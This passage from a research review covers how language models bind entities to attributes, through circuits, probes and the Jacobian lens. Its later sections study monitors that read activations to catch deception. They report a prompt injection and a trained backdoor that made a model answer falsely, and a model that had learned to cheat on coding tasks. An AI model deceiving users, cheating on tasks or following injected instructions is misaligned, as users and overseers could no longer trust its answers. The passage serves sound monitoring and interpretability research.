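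To answer a question about z, the network then only has to find the address z. The evidence is strongest for the first two steps of a chain, since patching had weaker effects at the third and fourth. The addresses are the variables' own names, so this is closer to the lexical mechanism than to an abstract tag. The network doesn't seem to keep a full list of values in one place. Linear probes at the line breaks recovered at most 31 percent of the assigned variables' values.

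The network kept its early guess alongside the systematic method. When the answer was on the first line, the network's first layers still sent the digit straight to the final token at the end of training. This caused errors on programs of unfamiliar length. Accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on the first line of a program with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, but stayed high when the answer was further down. The network could follow chains of up to 13 steps, as long as they didn't start on the first two lines. A network can have a general method of binding and still rely on a shortcut where the shortcut usually worked in training.

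### Which data lead to abstract labels?

Li and Webb, whose small networks learned to answer questions such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", systematically varied the training data and the architecture. Most of their experiments used a related task about abstract roles. The network receives three words in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new words, and must complete the same pattern with them. After "cat dog dog sun hat", the answer is "hat", and after "cat dog cat sun hat", "sun". The experiments used arbitrary tokens in place of these words.

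Li and Webb based the task on *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which describes attention heads in Llama3-70B that convert words into abstract variables such as A and B. Later heads continue the pattern using these variables and then retrieve the matching word. Their own networks learned only the first stage, converting words into variables, and applied the pattern differently.

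Li and Webb tested for abstract roles by again using an averaged difference, now between activations at the third word, to switch one pattern to the other. The *flip rate* is how often the network then gives the answer that fits the other pattern. They generally measured it when the network first reached 95 percent accuracy.

| What they varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
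| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of training sequences | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words with a fixed role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The first row is the least informative, because networks trained on 200 sequences never learned to solve new ones. In the third row, the ten patterns were also five words long instead of three, so the extra length may have contributed.

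The last row shows that a network can learn a shortcut instead of an abstract role. If "dog" only appears as a B, a network can recognise ABB from the third word without comparing it with the first two. Networks trained this way almost perfectly solved new sequences that kept each word in its usual role. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks trained on 100 words failed, but those trained on much larger vocabularies still succeeded. Learning a separate role for each of thousands of words is presumably harder than learning to compare words.

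The binding task gave similar results. As the share of words that served only as entities or only as attributes rose from zero to 100 percent, the flip rate for the binding label fell from 100 to 44 percent. This is puzzling, because knowing that "Alice" is always an entity doesn't reveal whether she is friendly or tall. If Li and Webb measured this flip rate on reversed sequences, as they did in the other task, the networks may have performed poorly because the words were in unfamiliar roles. Most names and places keep their roles in ordinary text, yet language models still learn tags. The low flip rate of 23 percent with five words is easier to explain, because so few words allow at most 800 different sequences, and a network can memorise them all.

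The label also worked for entities that Li and Webb had not used to estimate it. They traced it to two attention heads in the first layer by comparing "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer to both is "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one and second in the other. Copying these heads' output from the first sequence to the second moved the model's answer towards "tall", the attribute in the second sequence's first pair.

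The label in Li and Webb's experiments may be simpler than the tags in language models. Every sequence has the same layout, so the first pair always occupies the same two token positions, and the network could use position as the label. Dai and colleagues separated order of mention from token position in language models and found that the tags follow order of mention. Li and Webb's experiments therefore show what leads a network to learn a label that doesn't depend on the words, but not how it learns to count the pairs in a text of varying length.

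Less varied data can also delay an abstract mechanism without preventing it. With 50 words, a 12-layer network reached 95 percent accuracy on the pattern task while its flip rate was still zero. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A two-layer network took longer to learn the task, but by then its flip rate was already 96 percent. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

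Changes to the architecture mattered much less. On the pattern task, the flip rate stayed at 100 percent when queries, keys and values were identical or when each token position had its own weights. It was about 90 percent when a small network replaced the multiplication of queries and keys. A feed-forward network without attention also reached 100 percent, though it needed about 40,000 steps to learn the task instead of 20,000. That network takes at most 16 tokens as input, so the result doesn't show that attention is unnecessary for binding in long texts.

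A large vocabulary isn't essential either. Wu and colleagues' programs use only 26 letters and ten digits. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on facts about products, written with 16 symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next. It learned rules that worked for any assignment of symbols, and its accuracy on questions it couldn't answer by copying rose abruptly during training. In both tasks, the network has to work out what each symbol stands for from the text, so memorising fixed meanings doesn't help.

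### Does fine-tuning add a new mechanism?

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model, usually on a narrower set of data. Before their work on lookbacks, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested its effect on binding in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They used lists of objects in seven boxes, like those in Dai and colleagues' experiments. In Llama-7B, they found that the answer depended on a *circuit*, a set of connected components, made up of 72 attention heads in four groups.

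| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | The box's letter in the list | Collect information about the surrounding phrase |
| 20 | The box's letter in the question | Detect the object's position in the list |
| 7 | The last token | Pass the position on |
| 40 | The last token | Use the position to retrieve the object |

The first group's role is the least certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where its heads attend. To test the 72-head circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Guessing among the seven objects would be correct 14 percent of the time.

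| Model | Further training | Full model | Llama-7B's 72 heads alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without added matrices | 82% | 72% |

Further training on arithmetic made the models better at saying what is in a box, and the original 72 heads still accounted for most of their performance on this task. The groups of heads had the same functions in all four models. However, a new search in Goat-7B found a larger circuit of 175 heads, which included about three quarters of those 72.

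The best evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing ability comes from running Llama-7B with only the attention heads in Goat-7B's circuit. Llama-7B's accuracy rose from 66 to 77 percent with no change to its weights. Much of the improved ability was evidently present before fine-tuning, but other heads interfered with it.

Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying from the heads that retrieve the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, but this doesn't show where in the circuit the improvement arose, because those outputs already contain the answer. Copying from the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially, so part of the improvement must come before the model retrieves the object.

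The 72 heads match the full model's accuracy, so they are sufficient for the task, but they may use more than position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later criticised the positional account because it predicted the models' behaviour only weakly in texts with seven boxes. Their criticism does not apply to the circuit itself, and Tang and colleagues found four groups of heads with similar roles in CodeLlama-13B.

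Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that the claim about fine-tuning may hold only for tasks that the original model already does well. They fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks they initially did badly. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits kept mostly the same components, but the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. Both findings could be right, because Prakash and colleagues compared heads, not all the connections between them, and Wang and colleagues didn't study binding.

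*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) gives some support for this idea, but the support is indirect because the tests measured the models' answers and not their mechanisms. Continued training on computer code made the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models better at tracking the changing contents of boxes, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained little.

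The original heads can also remain in use after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. At each label, the model stores the kind of sentence that came before as a key and the label as a value. The heads that retrieved labels in the base model still retrieved them after instruction tuning.

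### Further training can replace position with word identity

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, found a case in which further training changed the mechanism itself. Their texts list coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, assign an item to each, and then ask which item belongs to the red shape. A 12-layer transformer trained on texts with up to eight shapes solved such texts perfectly but averaged 37.2 percent accuracy on longer ones. Patching showed that it relied almost entirely on position.

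Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with pictures in place of the list of coloured shapes, and later with a mixture of pictures and text. The network never saw more than eight shapes at once, yet its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5 percent. It now mostly found the item by matching colours and shapes, as in the lexical mechanism. They attribute the change to the pictures, where a shape can appear anywhere, so its position doesn't help the network find the item.

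Pictures also use more tokens than the short texts, so the network might have improved just because it trained on longer inputs. To check this, the researchers added filler tokens to the text. The filler raised the text-only network's accuracy to 57.5 percent, but the network still relied mainly on position. Training with both pictures and filler gave the highest accuracy, 83.6 percent.

Qwen models shifted in the same direction. In three generations, the image-text model had a higher ratio of lexical to positional influence than its text-only counterpart. The ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. The first two differences are small, and the released models may differ in more than their training on images.

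*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* also concludes that image models acquire binding through training, because binding varies between models. It does not establish how different training objectives produce binding.

Networks therefore often learn tags based on order, but not under all training conditions. These tags work well when order reliably identifies a pair, as in short lists. When position is uninformative, a network has to match the items themselves, and when words have fixed roles, it may not need an abstract role at all. Ordinary text contains clues in both order and wording, which may be why language models combine positional and lexical mechanisms in long lists. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to learn this mixture because natural language is irregular, but they tested the idea only by adding filler to artificial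 texts.

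## Can a probe or monitor read who has what, or who did what?

Some researchers hope to catch harmful plans by monitoring a model's activations before it answers. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows why binding matters for this with two propositions, "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the ...". Both involve the same four concepts (model, user, plan, deceive), so a monitor that lists the active concepts gives the same output for both, even though only the first is a reason to stop the model.

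### Reading whole facts from activations

Monitors can already read some bindings. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) turned a model's activations into a list of facts, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). A separate probe for every possible fact would be impractical, so they read the names and attributes separately, then paired them using a score for how strongly two tokens are bound.

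The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gave six facts, the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people. There is one *domain probe* for names and one for each kind of attribute, and each probe checks the activation at every token. A probe has a vector for each value, such as "nurse", calculated as the average of the activations that represent that value minus the average over all values. The probe outputs the value whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if every product is below a threshold.

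The method then assigns each attribute to the name with the highest binding score. It doesn't need a separate probe for the relation, because an occupation can only belong in WorksAs.

### Finding the directions that bind

The score builds on binding ID vectors, the tags that Feng and Steinhardt swapped between pairs. They used averages to estimate the differences between tags, but these did not show how a name's tag relates to the matching attribute's tag. Feng and colleagues assume that a matrix H connects the two, so that b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(m) is large only when k = m.

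They estimated H from the model's own response to small changes, because an H fitted to labelled pairs would reflect only the tags in those texts. In a text with two name-attribute pairs, they erased the binding by moving the two names' tags to their midpoint and the two attributes' tags to theirs. They then added a vector x to one name and a vector y to its attribute, and subtracted x from the other name and y from the other attribute. The binding strength F(x, y) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, averaged over questions about each person.

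Without any tags, the model has to guess and F is 0.5. Adding x alone doesn't help, because the names now differ but the attributes still have nothing to match them with. F rises only if x and y fit together. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and

F(x, y) = 0.5 + 0.2x₁y₁.

At x = y = 0, all the first derivatives are zero. The second derivative with respect to x₁ and y₁ is 0.2, and those for the other combinations of coordinates are zero, so

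H = [[0.2, 0], [0, 0]].

This identifies the first coordinate as the one that carries the tags. Tulu's activations have 5,120 coordinates. Feng and colleagues used the singular value decomposition of H to find the 50 directions with the strongest interactions, which span the *binding subspace*. The score for two tokens is the dot product of their activations within this subspace, with more weight on the stronger directions.

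Feng and colleagues tested the subspace on texts with three pairs. When they exchanged only the part of the activations in this subspace between two names or two attributes, the model swapped the bindings. This worked even for the third pair, although they had calculated H from texts with only two. A subspace trained directly to make swaps work in two-pair texts failed to swap the second and third pairs. However, the binding score did not clearly separate the second entity from the third, and Feng and colleagues consider it too noisy for texts with more than two entities.

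### How often the facts are right

They built the probes using simple templates and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact. The table shows how often all six facts were right, and the average overlap with the true list (the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in at least one).

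| Text | Probes: all right | Probes: overlap | Answers: all right | Answers: overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| English stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
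| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing the binding subspace with a random one of the same size cut the overlap on templates from 0.99 to 0.33. A method that found every name and attribute but got half the pairings wrong would also score 0.33, because its list of six facts and the true list would share three of nine distinct facts. Many of the errors made with the actual binding subspace come from the domain probes. The food probe, for instance, found the right foods in only 58 percent of the Spanish stories.

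### When the answer contradicts the text

The lower rows of the table show the probes' main attraction, which is that they can recover facts even when the model answers wrongly. Feng and colleagues put the sentence "Always answer the opposite" before each text to imitate a *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The model's answers became unreliable, but the probes' accuracy barely changed. For the last row, they trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. This gave it a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only appears under certain conditions. The probes still recovered most of the facts.

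This is partly because the question comes after the text, so it can't affect the activations at the names and attributes. A model can encode the facts correctly and still give a false answer. A monitor could therefore check the model's answers against the facts decoded from its activations, without detecting the concept "deceive". At present it would raise many false alarms, because the probes made at least one mistake in 45 percent of English stories, and each mistake could make a truthful answer look like a lie.

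Gender bias is a harder case because it can affect the binding itself. In one text, the nurse lives in Singapore, the CEO lives in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. The model may still answer that the CEO is male. Feng and colleagues compared the binding score of "CEO" and "female" with that of "CEO" and "male". The scores were much less biased than the answers, but they were still more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype. So bias seems to influence both how the model binds attributes and how it answers questions about them.

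Dai and colleagues repeated this test with their grid of entity and relation indices. They predicted the entity's index from the activation at the gender word, and were right in 95 percent of stereotypical texts and 94 percent of the others. Both figures are higher than those Feng and colleagues reported. But Dai and colleagues' main experiments used newer models than Tulu, so the improvement may not be due to the method alone.

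None of this would yet separate the two propositions about deception, because the binding score is symmetric: "model" and "user" get the same score whichever comes first in the comparison. This doesn't matter for Greg and "nurse", because the domain probes show which is the person and which is the occupation. When two entities could each fill either role, the monitor also has to identify which is the agent (the one who acts) and which is the patient (the one acted on). Feng and colleagues leave such roles to future work.

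### A list of words the model is ready to say

Probes for particular facts only find what their designers thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a more open-ended method, the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later.

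To calculate these directions, the researchers computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to an activation h in layer ℓ changes the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. They averaged it over tokens and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix Jₗ for each layer, then multiplied it by the matrix W that normally turns final activations into scores for words. Each row of WJₗ is the lens vector for one token. The token's score is the dot product of this vector with h, up to some rescaling, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

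The researchers approximate an activation by a sum of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They call the best such approximation the activation's *J-space component*. They propose that this component acts as a *workspace*, holding the concepts that the model can report and reason with. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. Swapping the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" made the model answer "rugby".

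The component contained a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the vectors for individual concepts. But swapping concepts along it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swaps along the much larger remainder.

The lens is attractive for monitoring because it can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, it showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's reply to an ordinary request for code.

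But such words don't show who is tricking whom. In other tests, the researchers took "fake" as a sign that the model had recognised an artificial test scenario, so the same word can reflect a plan to deceive or a suspicion of being deceived. Its position offers a clue, though not a conclusive one, because a word at the start of the model's reply is more likely to concern the model's own plans.

A J-space component is by definition a sum of concept vectors, one per word, so swapping the agent and the patient can change it only by changing which words are active or how strongly. The workspace researchers acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are bound together, and that the model may organise them in ways the lens misses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, also expects the lens to produce many false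 positives. It recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

### Testing the workspace for roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the workspace distinguishes agents from patients in three open models. They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. The sentences varied who acted, who was mentioned first and the grammatical construction, so that word order alone would not reveal the role. They trained linear probes to tell whether a given person was the agent. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence, and guessing would score 0.50.

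| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything except the J-space component | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace with 16 dimensions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component, from 16 lens vectors | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The random subspace is a control, since any small part of an activation would hold less information than the whole. Its score is also close to chance, so the J-space component isn't unusual in containing little about roles. For single concepts, however, this small component has far more influence than expected from its size.

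A linear probe might miss a role that depends on a combination of words. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest lens words included "Passive". Knowing that a sentence is passive tells you whether the doctor is the agent only if you also know the order of the names. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tried probes that multiply coordinates. At the word for the person, these probes scored 0.522 on the J-space component in Qwen and 0.449 in Gemma-3-12B, so they found no such combination there.

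### Does a role probe work for new people?

The near-perfect scores for the whole residual stream come from probes whose training data included the same pair of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283, well below chance. They attribute the drop to the test's design, because the score fell for every part of the activation.

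A more specific reason may be what the labels mean. At the end of a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, a single activation represents both people, so "agent" has to mean something like "the doctor is the agent". That meaning has no natural equivalent in a sentence about a driver and a passenger.

At the word "doctor" itself, the label can mean "this person is the agent", which could be the same for everyone. Probes there did transfer, but only weakly, scoring 0.594 to 0.644 on the whole residual stream and 0.510 to 0.524 on the J-space component. In Qwen, the random subspace scored 0.713, higher than the whole stream, which suggests that probes on the whole stream learned details of the training pairs that didn't carry over. The activations evidently determine who did what, but these experiments provide little evidence of one role direction that a monitor could use for any pair of people.

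### Can steering change who did what?

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the role the model assigned to a person. They asked "Who treated someone?" after each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two answers. In one example, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer" was as follows:

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
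| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The average is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. Suppose we add a vector to the activation at "doctor". If the vector only makes the model more likely to output "doctor", all four numbers rise by the same amount and the gap doesn't change. If it makes the model treat the doctor as the agent, it should mainly raise the two negative numbers, which narrows the gap.

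The added vectors changed the answers. In Gemma-3-12B, they moved the log ratio by +0.94 in one direction and −0.99 in the other, while a random vector moved it by −0.01. But they didn't narrow the gap. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest vector widened it by 0.18, and a vector for someone who wasn't in the sentence widened it by 0.22. The effects in the other two models were much smaller and no larger than those of the control.

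This is weak evidence about the workspace, because the vectors were poorly suited to the test. Dawlah and colleagues chose them by calculating which change to the activation would most increase the score of one person's name relative to the other's, averaged over sentences with both roles. This finds a direction for saying "doctor", so we would expect it to affect the answer and not the binding. The procedure they describe also doesn't confine the vectors to the workspace. Another method targets the role more directly by subtracting the average activation for patients from the average for agents. At the end of the sentence, however, it gave unstable directions that didn't change the answers.

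Dawlah and colleagues' check on the editing method also failed. Swapping the lens vectors for two people, such as the doctor and the nurse, should have made the model name the other person, just as swapping "soccer" and "rugby" had changed Claude's answer. But the swap changed the other person's probability by at most 0.0048 in any of the three models. Dawlah's team edited a single layer at one token, whereas the workspace researchers swapped the vectors at every token. By that layer, about three quarters of the way through the model, other tokens may already have held the information the team was trying to change.

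### Removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues got a stronger result in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, by removing part of the workspace. When they erased the ten most active lens directions at the word for the person, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 0.990 to 0.740. Accuracy was still 0.920 on a control task that asked which of the two people matched a professional description. Compared with the control task, the model lost an extra 27.5 percent of its margin on roles. The extra loss was 0.6 percent when they erased random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Erasing the directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

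Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B among the models without damage specific to binding, but only Qwen clearly showed no effect. Gemma's accuracy on roles fell from 0.883 to 0.736, and the extra loss was 27.3 percent, almost the same as in the larger model. They discount this result because the control task was not equally difficult for Gemma, and because erasing random directions also caused an extra loss of 10.1 percent.

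The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT is consistent with the probes' failure to read roles from the workspace. To answer who treated whom, a model needs both the role and the person's identity, and the workspace could supply information about the person that the model needs to connect the two. It is unclear why the models differ, because Gemma-3-27B-IT is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and the only one of the three trained to follow instructions.

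The workspace researchers do not appear to have replied by early December 2026. Their evidence comes from Claude models, and the workspace may be less developed in the open models. The review that Anthropic requested reproduced several of the original findings in Qwen3.6-27B, but not those on arithmetic or poetry.

### From sentences to a model's own plans

The poor transfer to new people may matter less for a deception monitor, because it mainly needs to handle one pair, the model and the user, and probes trained on a single pair can be very accurate. A monitor might also use roles relative to the speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions in Claude for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. A similar code for intentions would distinguish the model's plan from the user's, but nobody has shown that one exists.

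Training the probe is the harder part. Dawlah and colleagues could label their examples because each sentence stated who did what. When a model plans to deceive someone, the prompt usually doesn't state the plan, and a probe that detects sentences about deception may not detect the model's own intention. The researchers also used only English sentences with an agent and a patient or a giver and a recipient, and did not test plans that involve several people.

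*Before the Choice* (2026) comes closer to this problem by probing a model's own decisions. A linear probe could read which action the model had chosen with an accuracy of about 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer. But probes had difficulty recovering the arbitrary label the text had attached to that action, although a control that used the text itself recovered it easily. These comparisons were exploratory, and the result depended partly on how the researchers represented the labels. For example, using the activation where the model reads each label changed what the probe could learn.
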